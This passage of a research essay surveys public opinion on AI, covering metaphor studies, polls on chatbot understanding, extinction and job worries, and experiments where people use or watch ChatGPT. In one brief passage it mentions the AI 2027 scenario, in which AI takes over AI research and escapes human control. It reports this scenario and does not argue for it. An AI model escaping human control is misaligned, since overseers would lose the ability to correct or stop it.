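The product that first comes to mind reveals little about what people think AI is. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, used metaphors to study this, because people often struggle to describe their view of a complicated technology directly. In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 Americans and asked them for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like ___ because ___". They told participants that accuracy didn't matter. They disabled copying and pasting, then removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, which left 11,790.

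The team first used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers got similar numbers. A clustering program then sorted about 80 percent of the answers into 50 groups. The researchers read through the groups and merged related ones until they agreed on 20. For instance, they merged answers about a chef mixing ingredients with answers about stringing ideas together, and named the group "synthesizer". Finally, they added the leftover answers that were close enough to one of the 20 groups.

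| What AI is like | Share of answers | Trend, May 2023 to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife | 10% | no clear change |
| Brain | 10% | no clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | less common |
| Assistant | 8% | more common |
| Robot | 8% | more common |
| Computer | 7% | less common |
| Genie or fortune teller | 4% | no clear change |
| Child | 4% | more common |
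| Teacher | 3% | more common |
| Friend | 2% | more common |
| God | 1% | more common |
| Thief | 0.5% | no clear change |

No single image of AI dominates the answers. Tools, search engines, computers and libraries together make up just under a third. Brains, robots, genies and gods make up nearly a quarter, and these present AI as something significant. Some participants were lukewarm. One compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time, because such uncles "have a lot to say but don't understand the context." Another likened it to a tame wolf, really cool but potentially dangerous.

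Cheng and colleagues then scored every metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they used a language model to judge whether "he" or "it" was more natural in the sentence. "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher", so a teacher counts as human-like. For the other two, they measured how close each answer was in meaning to lists of words that people associate with warmth or coldness, and with competence or incompetence.

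Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34 percent more common and the average warmth score rose by 41 percent. The average competence score fell by 8 percent, even though the models improved a great deal between the spring of 2023 and the summer of 2024. People may have seen more of AI's mistakes as they used it more. Or the change in metaphors may have lowered the score, since "friend" suggests more warmth and less competence than "computer", whatever the speaker thinks of AI's abilities.

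Individual scores are rough. "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" were scored as warm, while an answer about having a "forever friend" was scored as cold and incompetent. Such errors may cancel out in an average of thousands of scores, but they are a reason not to rely on a fall of 8 percent.

People whose metaphors for AI scored high on warmth or competence trusted it more and were readier to adopt it, while those who called AI a thief were much less so. The full model explains 21 percent of the differences in trust between people. Age, sex, ethnicity, the date and how much people use AI account for 12 of those 21 points, and the metaphors and scores add 9, though the abstract describes the metaphors as strong predictors of trust. Each person answered only once, so the study can't show whether trusting AI leads people to call it a friend or the other way round.

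The shift towards seeing AI as warm may affect how people receive warnings more than the shift away from seeing it as competent, because it is harder to imagine a friend or a teacher doing something terrible than a robot doing so. The researchers worry about the shift towards warmth mainly because people may rely too much on a system that makes things up. They didn't ask about catastrophe, and a question about how AI works would not prompt people to mention it.

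Most British people who used AI weekly in 2025 found their exchanges with it only slightly or moderately human-like. Enock and Margetts found that 45 percent chose "slightly", 36 percent "moderately" and only 5 percent "completely".

### How people think a chatbot works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults about AI and made the full data public. In *How do people think AI works?*, the education researcher Mishra (2026) examined the answers about how chatbots work. While 86 percent of respondents correctly said that chatbots answer questions in writing, far fewer knew how. Forty-five percent thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a human in the background writes each reply.

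Only 28 percent chose the answer Searchlight counted as correct, that the chatbot guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Regular users did about the same, at 27 percent. Battiston and colleagues similarly found that 24 percent of people knew how language models work.

Mishra thinks this causes misplaced trust, because people who believe the chatbot retrieves verified facts have little reason to check them. Only 51 percent knew that AI "hallucinations" are things the system makes up. In the British survey, 69 percent at least somewhat trusted what chatbots told them about legal matters, and 67 percent about health.

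Picturing AI as a database also makes it look less capable than it is. A system that only looks things up can't prove a theorem nobody has written down in that form, break a cipher nobody has solved, or pursue a goal. So the same mistaken belief can lead someone both to trust a chatbot too much about a tax deadline and to find warnings about AI absurd. Because one person can overestimate AI in some ways and underestimate it in others, a single score for how impressed they are would miss both errors.

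Some of the 45 percent may have been less wrong than they appear, because chatbots now often search the web before they answer, which to a user looks much like looking up an answer. The answer counted as correct describes how the model produces text, but not how well. When Cheng and colleagues collected metaphors for AI, one respondent described it as a computer that predicts the next word and "has no understanding". That person would have passed the Searchlight question but could still have been badly wrong about what such a computer can do.

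Other people overestimate AI more dramatically. In a 2023 survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. People who make such a forecast expect AI to keep developing, though sentience is not the same as human-level ability.

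### "Frivolous" or "useful but ordinary"

The most common requests to chatbots are for help with things people need to do anyway, while entertainment is a minority use and companionship a small one. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of chatbot users said chatbots make them more productive, and 58 percent said chatbots keep them better informed. None of this evidence supports the idea that the public finds AI frivolous.

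Few users were enthusiastic, though. Only 21 percent said that chatbots help their productivity a lot. The most common answer to how much they enjoy using them was "some", and 74 percent said chatbots make them neither happier nor unhappier. Users seem to see chatbots as useful but ordinary, and the half of Americans who don't use them seem closer to uninterested.

People can find today's AI ordinary and still expect something very different to follow. In the Pew survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, which suggests that most don't expect it to stay as it is. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), by Gustavo Moreira and colleagues, compared 330 Americans with 100 people whom *Time* magazine had named as influential in AI. Members of the public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential people talked more about regulation.

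The British survey offers one sign that regular users worry less. Their odds of saying they worried about the risks of chatbots were about a third of other respondents' odds, and they scored 19 points higher on a 100-point scale that ran from more harms to more benefits. Both results fit the affect heuristic better than the popular explanation. But people who were never worried may simply be more willing to use chatbots. The questions were also about chatbots, not about what Anthropic or OpenAI might build next.

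### The case that the public is broadly right

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the view of AI as ordinary is mostly correct. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They expect AI to change the world as those technologies did, over decades and with people in charge, and they reject the idea that it is a new kind of being to which history is no guide.

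Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advances in AI capability take time to affect society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws then adapt. The later stages are slow for reasons that a better model doesn't remove. Electric motors, for example, took about forty years to transform factories. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. They benefited when they rebuilt the factory around many small motors, retrained the workers and changed how they managed them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption of AI to be slower still in medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous.

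Headline figures for adoption can overstate how much people use AI. One study found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most of them used it rarely, so their use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

OpenAI's later records fit this quite well. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, so its user base has grown extremely fast. But they use it mainly for advice, information and help with wording, and a typical paying subscriber uses a seventh as much reasoning as a heavy user. If impact depends on how deeply people use AI, someone who says it hasn't changed her life much may be right.

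On catastrophic risk, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's abilities from the power people give it. A very capable system can do little harm if nobody connects it to anything important, and companies have their own reasons not to hand decisions to software they can't rely on. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work. They accept that accidents and misuse will happen, and want societies to prepare for them much as they do for other hazards.

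Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads faster than electricity did, because individual professionals start using a chatbot without waiting for their institution to reorganise. The project also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon escapes human control. That scenario doesn't depend on wide adoption, because AI only has to speed up research inside one laboratory, which can adopt its own model on the day it finishes training it.

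The two sides disagree less about the present than their titles suggest. In a joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, they agreed that AI would behave as a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if they came soon. They still disagree about whether and when such systems will arrive.

Events since then have helped both. Public models now complete much longer tasks, and teams of agents have done mathematics that no one would have given to a chatbot in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that these are gains in capability, and that garden centres still employ bookkeepers. Programming is a harder case for them, because programmers moved from chat windows to agents within a couple of years, in a field where a computer can check the results at once and a person can change tools without asking anyone. The heaviest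 users in OpenAI's comparison are its own staff, the group the AI Futures Project would look at first.

The public has better grounds for doubting some warnings than others. Amodei's forecast of rapid white-collar job losses requires thousands of employers to reorganise their offices, and people who have seen how slowly their own employer replaces its software have some reason to doubt the timetable. The catastrophic warnings don't depend on widespread adoption, because a laboratory could lose control of a system it has never released, even while most people were still using free chatbots for tasks such as editing emails.

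## Polls on how worried people are and how high AI ranks

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, even when the question is about human survival. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The first two numbers should be much lower if knowing AI as a chatbot made most people dismiss catastrophic warnings.

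A Politico poll from the same month had similar results. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported that most Americans believed AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Both polls followed a burst of warnings from people in the industry, so the public may have been unusually nervous at the time.

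Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose agents, although the best-known catastrophic warnings are about AI that nobody can control. Someone can think of AI as only a tool and still fear what a hostile government would do with it.

In the same poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust can make people dismiss these leaders' warnings, but it may also add to their worry, because they doubt the leaders will be careful.

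### Milder questions and the trend since 2021

Questions about AI in general also get negative answers. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a public that wants AI slowed but not stopped.

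Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys by different organisations and found that wording matters a good deal, mainly because many people choose a middle answer if they can. Gallup (2026) offered a middle answer and found that Americans had cooled toward AI after two years of improving attitudes. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) did not offer one, and almost four times as many people gave a positive answer as in Gallup's survey.

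| Poll in 2026 | Adults | Choice offered | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 3,488 | more concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | more harm or more good | nearly 40% | about half | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 1,397 | more harm or more good in daily life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 | too quickly or too slowly | 64% | 25% | 8% |

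Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys that Roser compared. Strong feelings were also mostly negative. In an October Ipsos survey, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good".

Pew's question goes back further than the others. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. By the following summer the figure was 52 percent, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Concern held steady even though chatbots became an everyday product and the models improved enormously in those three years. It seems most likely that many people formed an attitude during the first rush of news about ChatGPT and have kept it, though familiarity with chatbots might also have lowered concern by about as much as the gains in capability raised it.

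Overall concern has held steady, but McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, describe a rise among the young. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) puts the share who are more worried than excited at 55 percent, the first majority in that age group since Pew began asking. Young adults also use chatbots more than older people do.

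The gap between liberals and conservatives has also grown. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups have access to the same chatbots, so experience with them is a poor explanation for a change only among liberals. Liberals may instead be reacting to what politicians and commentators they trust say about AI, or to the Trump administration's closeness to the industry.

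YouGov's panel is open to anyone who signs up, and Roser left such polls out because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3 percent on its randomly recruited panel. A change over time is somewhat more reliable than a single figure if the panel's faults stay about the same. Pew's June survey also found a party gap, with 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited, though the gap was smaller and the question milder.

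### What "concerned" can mean

A person can be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten humanity without thinking it likely, just as homeowners can be somewhat concerned about fire without expecting one. Roser reasonably takes Quinnipiac's 73 percent as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk, but they might put that risk at one in ten thousand or one in two.

Far fewer people agree when a pollster asks whether extinction is likely. The American magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Quinnipiac's result may differ partly because its poll was later, but "likely" is also a much stronger claim than "could potentially".

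How likely people think AI is to cause extinction also depends on the time period. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults. It estimated that 9 percent of the population thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. When asked for the most likely cause of extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI. People can therefore see AI as a real threat to humanity and still rank several other threats higher.

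Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some Americans whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others whether they agreed with the reverse. About 60 percent agreed with the first statement and 57 percent with the second. Quinnipiac's survival question may have a similar effect because it mentions only a danger, though it does not ask people to agree or disagree. Pew's question is more balanced because it offers both concern and excitement, and Pew varies which of the two people see first.

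People also form opinions on the spot. When George Bishop and colleagues asked about a nonexistent "Public Affairs Act," about a third of respondents gave an opinion. Only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had no answer when asked whether AI might threaten human survival, a question on which specialists disagree. Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer on AI. About a fifth of people choose it on some questions, Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

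Some of the 73 percent had therefore probably not thought much about the question before the pollster called. Their answers could still be sincere, as Ruth's was when she said she worried very much. But they would be easier to change than opinions people have held for years, and a politician can learn little from them about how these respondents will vote.

### How high AI ranks

Only 6 percent of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain also reports that 25 percent thought AI was likely to cause extinction but left it out of their top two, so more than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction ranked other issues higher.

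The same figures imply that only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top. The other 4 percent who ranked it there must have had different reasons, perhaps jobs, data centers or their children's schooling. So most of the few voters who consider AI a leading issue don't seem to do so because of the catastrophic warnings.

The title of Jain's piece suggests that the other voters "don't care", which may be unfair to them. A voter might expect extinction, but not for two hundred years, or have a rent increase to deal with this month. She might also think that no politician will help, which would give her little reason to vote on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said they trusted neither party to handle AI well.

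The same pattern appeared before 2026 and outside the United States. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public awareness of AI's risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and AI ranked low among the problems they cared about. The result is more believable because an organisation with that aim would presumably have preferred a higher ranking. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 percent of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

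AI may have risen in the ranking since the summer, but the September polls don't establish that. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) included AI among seven "top issues", next to health care and the cost of living, and 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But the pollster chose the seven issues, and voters didn't have to say how much they would give up for the guardrails. When asked which party would handle each issue better, 16 percent of voters had no opinion on AI, compared with 4 to 6 percent on the other six. Many people apparently have not yet connected AI to their party loyalties.

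A low rank for "AI" can also hide worries about its effects. A graduate who can't find a first job because companies use AI instead may tell a pollster that the most important problem is unemployment. Ruth petitioned against the data center because of her electricity bill. If AI does cause economic disruption, the added concern may appear in the rankings mostly under other issues.

### Jobs in general and one's own job

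People are more pessimistic about jobs than about almost anything else to do with AI. In Pew's June survey, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Five percent expected more jobs. In the Gallup survey, nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs within a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

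These majorities don't necessarily accept the economic warnings. Someone who expects a small decline in jobs by 2046 would give the same answer to Pew as someone who expects mass unemployment by 2030.

Workers are much calmer about their own jobs. In March, 70 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would probably reduce the number of job opportunities. But only 30 percent of employed adults were at least somewhat concerned that it could make their own job obsolete, as eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* reports. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac said people are readier to predict a tougher job market "than to picture themselves on the losing end". Similarly, YouGov (2026) found that more Americans expected AI to hurt the economy than to help it, but that they were split on its effect on their own lives.

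Workers can be right to expect both that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that they will keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine workers in ten would keep theirs, and a roofer might reasonably expect to be among them. Psychologists have documented that people are too optimistic about their own chances of many other misfortunes, from divorce to heart attacks. To show that workers are too optimistic about AI, pollsters would have to ask each of them for the chance of losing their own job to it, and then compare the average with the share of jobs the same people expect AI to eliminate.

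The popular explanation might still apply to people's own jobs. Ruth may conclude from the invented tax deadline that AI can't replace her, even while she expects it to replace others. But the gap does not appear on every question. In Pew's February survey, more adults expected AI to affect them negatively than positively. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026) shows that younger people were more pessimistic than older people about AI's effects on both society and themselves.

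### The public and the experts

American AI experts, like the German ones, are less worried than the public about AI's effects. In 2024 Pew asked the public and about 1,000 American experts many of the same questions. Most of the experts had presented or published at AI conferences. According to *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds*, 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. The difference was largest on how people do their jobs, where 73 percent of experts and 23 percent of the public expected a positive effect. Thirty-nine percent of the experts expected fewer jobs overall, compared with 64 percent of the public.

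On jobs, the public already agreed with Amodei more than most experts did. Experts understand the technology better, but they have also chosen to make careers of it, and few of them are likely to be the first to lose their jobs to it. A call-centre worker may have thought harder than an AI expert about what happens to call centres. The expert answers are also two years old, and experts today might be less relaxed about jobs after watching agents take over much of programming.

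Experts who expect AI to be good on the whole can still see a serious chance of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 5 percent. Question wording can affect even specialists' answers, and the median was twice as high, at 10 percent, for a slightly different question that mentioned humans being unable to control advanced AI.

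These medians can't be compared directly with the public's answers. A researcher who says 5 percent would presumably tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely, and might tell Quinnipiac that he is very concerned. If someone asked Ruth for a number, she might say 5 percent, 50 percent or that she has no idea. People who say "very concerned" may therefore agree with the researchers about the odds or be far more or less pessimistic.

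### Outside the United States

Americans are among the people most worried about AI, so US polls can't be assumed to reflect opinion elsewhere. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports on a 25-country survey in which the United States and Italy had the largest shares of people who were more concerned than excited about AI, at about half in each country. *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) gives the shares in South Korea and India as 16 percent and 19 percent.

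Pew extended the survey to 37 countries in 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) found that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. But concern was low in South Korea a year earlier, so wealth can't be the whole explanation.

People outside the United States also fear losing control of AI. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll in several countries in which many respondents called AI that "takes control" a major source of anxiety. It also noted a growing gap between countries, with people in advanced economies more worried about AI's effect on white-collar and entry-level jobs. Within the European Union, a European Commission survey cited by The Next Web found that fears of displacement were highest among younger, poorer and less educated workers. These groups only partly overlap with the entry-level office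 workers Amodei warned about.

People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Under the popular explanation, these countries should be less worried, because they have the most people who know AI as a helpful but unreliable chatbot.

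Within Britain, though, Enock and Margetts found that regular users worried less than other people. Both findings can be true, because wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many ways besides AI use, including how much people trust their governments and whether they expect their children to live better than they do. The British users may also have been less worried before they started using AI. Neither comparison shows whether starting to use a chatbot would make a particular person more or less afraid.

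## Experiments in which people use AI or watch it work

Randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot can show whether using it changes how worried they are. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK in July 2023. Those who used ChatGPT became more positive about AI and less likely to see it as a serious threat to humanity. They were no more worried about their own jobs than the people who worked without it.

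### Three office tasks, with or without ChatGPT

The polling company YouGov recruited the participants, all of whom had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to work without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated text. Participants earned twice YouGov's usual rate, and the top 10% of each group got a bonus.

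Both groups then answered the same questions, including two about losing their job in the next five years. One was how likely they were to lose it to software or a robot. The other was how likely they were to lose it because they weren't good enough with new technology or because someone with better technological skills would replace them. On average, using ChatGPT made no difference to either answer. Few people in either group expected to lose their job in either way.

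ChatGPT users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it. The researchers had predicted that users would fear more for their jobs and think worse of AI.

People worried less after using ChatGPT, and the vast majority rated it useful or very useful. Haslberger and colleagues think these users expected to benefit from it without considering that it might replace them. This fits the affect heuristic and contradicts the popular explanation that users are calm because chatbots disappoint them. Rewriting an email reveals almost nothing about whether a future AI system could escape human control, so some participants' views on that danger must have been easy to change.

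ChatGPT users also wanted the government to do more for workers. Support rose most clearly for government-provided training, while the evidence of increased support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs was weaker. They also placed themselves further to the left politically, possibly to be consistent with the answers they had just given about social policy.

Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to benefit from AI but worried about people who wouldn't. They did not preregister this explanation, and it does not fit easily with the users' more optimistic view of AI's effects. Alternatively, people who have just found ChatGPT useful may think everyone should learn to use it, which would also explain why training gained the most support.

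Job fears did not change on average, but they moved in opposite directions in some groups. Among people without a university degree, 6 percent of those who worked without ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their job for lack of technological skill, compared with 14 percent of those who used it. Among graduates, the figure was 11 percent without ChatGPT and 8 percent with it. It was also lower among women who used ChatGPT than among women who didn't, and slightly higher among men who used it. These subgroup results rest on small numbers of worried people and need repeating. But they suggest that a short session with a chatbot could make an office clerk more nervous about a colleague who is good with it, even if the clerk isn't afraid of the chatbot itself.

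Only 30 percent of the participants used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 23 percent never used it despite having an account. The results were similar when the researchers left out frequent users. Still, people who have opened an account are at least curious, whereas most Americans who avoid chatbots say they aren't interested. The researchers also asked their questions straight after the tasks, when any goodwill towards ChatGPT was fresh.

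The model is long outdated. In July 2023 the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which replied in text and could not open files or operate a browser. Repeating the experiment with a 2026 model and the same three tasks would show participants little of the progress since then, because GPT-3.5 could already tidy up an email. A useful repeat would need tasks that GPT-3.5 couldn't do, such as reconciling a month of accounts. People might find an agent that can do this even more helpful and worry still less, or they might notice how little of the job it leaves for them.

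### Watching ChatGPT do one's own work

The participants in Britain all did the same general office tasks, whatever their jobs. In *What if you see it?*, Gallego, Anelli and colleagues (2025) instead showed some workers a video of ChatGPT performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. These workers didn't use ChatGPT themselves. The full sample was about 6,000 people in Germany, Italy and the United States, from 98 occupations in which AI can do some of the tasks.

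On average, the video made people more optimistic about AI's impact, but a substantial share felt more threatened. The researchers had not designed the videos to make AI look good or bad. So even watching a machine do the central part of their job doesn't reliably alarm people. Translators, for example, may disagree about whether AI will end their profession or only take over the dull part of their work.

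According to Gallego (2026), workers who felt more threatened became more supportive of AI regulation, taxes on automation, trade protection and codetermination, which gives employees a say in how their company is run. Workers who became more optimistic became less supportive of these policies. The workers who felt more threatened also felt warmer towards "backlash" parties, broadly those that campaign against the political establishment.

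These comparisons are less certain than the average effect. The researchers could randomly assign people to watch a video, but not to feel threatened by it, and they could not see how a viewer would have felt without the video. They therefore used principal stratification, a statistical method that estimates effects separately for people who would react to the video in different ways. This method requires assumptions that random assignment alone does not guarantee.

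The evidence is less clear on whether threatened workers also want more redistribution. The 2025 summary of the experiment reported that they did, but by April 2026 Gallego was reporting that the effects were concentrated on new AI-specific policies rather than traditional welfare programmes. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports more support for restricting AI but no effect on support for classic redistribution.

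In the British experiment, people who had enjoyed using AI wanted fewer limits on it and more training for workers. The workers who felt threatened by the video wanted limits. Demonstrating AI to employees might therefore lead them to support different policies, depending on how each person reacts.

### Hours of use and kinds of task

Neither experiment shows what happens to people who use AI at work for months. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026, including roughly 7,500 who used generative AI in their jobs. They asked respondents to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

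The average answer was 20 percent. Workers who used AI on the job put the chance at 25 percent on average, and the others at 18 percent. A minority of very worried people raises these averages, which is why they seem high compared with polls in which workers express calm about their own jobs. Of the workers who didn't use AI, 53 percent put their risk below 5 percent.

Among people who used AI at work, each additional ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2 percentage point higher expected chance of job loss, after adjusting for age, sex, race, education and broad type of occupation. The typical user spent only five hours a week with AI, so hours of use can explain only a small part of the differences in fear of job loss.

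Fear also varied with what people used AI for. Hartley and colleagues split the users into a more fearful and a less fearful half and compared the tasks each half had selected from a list of 35.

| Task for which workers use AI | More fearful half | Less fearful half |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
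| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers think that people who use AI for drafting see it as help with their own work, while people who watch it write code or design a system see it doing the work itself. This explanation is plausible for programmers but harder to apply to equipment maintenance, since a mechanic who asks a chatbot about a faulty pump still has to fix the pump. The largest difference by far is in writing, so the table links writing to calm more clearly than it links any other use to fear.

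These findings are all correlational. Workers who already fear for their jobs may practise with AI to keep them. Employers may also push AI hardest where they are trying to cut costs, a possibility Hartley and colleagues take seriously elsewhere in their analysis. A worker at such a company would use AI more and have good reason to feel insecure, even if she had learned nothing new about her prospects from using it.

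The researchers also checked whether the feared job losses had begun. In the occupations most exposed to AI, they found no statistically significant fall in job postings through February 2025 or rise in layoffs through November 2025. They can't tell whether frightened workers are foreseeing losses that haven't arrived or misreading their own experience.

Experience may also affect fears for oneself and fears for society differently. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that in Denmark, and especially in India, workers who actively used AI saw more risk to their own jobs but less threat to society. The differences were modest, at 0.28 and 0.17 standard deviations, and this is again a correlation. Still, asking whether AI use calms or alarms people can be too simple, because the same person may become more worried about their job and less worried about society.

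### Working for an algorithm

Many people encounter AI when it makes decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan or an interview. A field experiment that began in February 2023 tested whether this experience changes people's politics. The researchers hired American workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and 1,502 of them completed the study.

The workers could get one of two jobs, a dull one that paid $1 or a more flattering one that paid $3. Some then read that an algorithm had judged their suitability and chosen their job, while others read that a named member of staff had done so. The assignment was in fact random, and everyone did the same work, rating how positive or negative expert comments were. Several days later the workers received a survey, from what looked like a different employer, about whether governments should use algorithms instead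 of officials for decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps.

Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to these opinions, even among workers whom it had supposedly turned down for the better job. But people who believed an algorithm had assigned them were less satisfied and put in less effort, and some complained that it couldn't know how well they would perform. So they disliked the algorithm but did not conclude that governments should avoid algorithms. By contrast, reading comments about AI's benefits or harms shifted opinions for days.

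One explanation comes from the political scientist Diana Mutz, who argued in 1994 that people often keep personal experiences separate from politics unless the media or politicians connect the two. Ruth may be annoyed for a week about the invented tax deadline without ever thinking that the government should regulate chatbots.

The experiment included no questions about mass job loss or catastrophe, so it has little direct bearing on warnings of either. The workers also never saw the algorithm do anything except apparently make a decision about them. Only 15 percent of them were familiar with ChatGPT, which had come out a few months earlier.

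### What people see AI do

These studies suggest that what people see AI do may affect their views more than whether they use it. Workers who only watched a video changed their minds about AI, and some felt more threatened. People who worked under an algorithm but never saw what it could do did not change their political opinions. Among regular users, using AI for drafting is associated with less fear, and using it for programming with more.

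The evidence is thin, though, because the studies differ in almost everything else, including the country, the year, the people and the questions. Some of it also points the other way, since most viewers of the videos saw AI do work central to their own occupation, yet the average viewer became more optimistic. Their reaction can't have depended only on what they saw. It may have depended as much on whether they expected to keep the time saved or lose their salary.

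A direct test would vary the task and the manner of contact separately. Researchers could recruit several thousand bookkeepers, translators and other office workers, including people who have never used a chatbot, and assign them at random to five groups:

- One group uses a current AI agent to draft emails.
- One group watches the agent draft emails.
- One group uses the agent for the core task of their own occupation.
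- One group watches the agent do that core task.
- One group does a similar task without AI.

The most informative comparison would be between people who only watch the agent do the core task and people who use it for emails. The watchers should change their views more than the email users if what people see matters more than use, and less if use matters more.

The researchers would need to question each person before and after, because otherwise they would see no change in a group where half the people became calmer and half more frightened. They should ask separately about people's own jobs, jobs in general and the risk of catastrophe. As in the Mechanical Turk experiment, they could send a later survey under another name, so that participants don't simply give the answers they think the researchers want. A gap of a month would show whether the effect outlasts the novelty.

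### The case for public demonstrations

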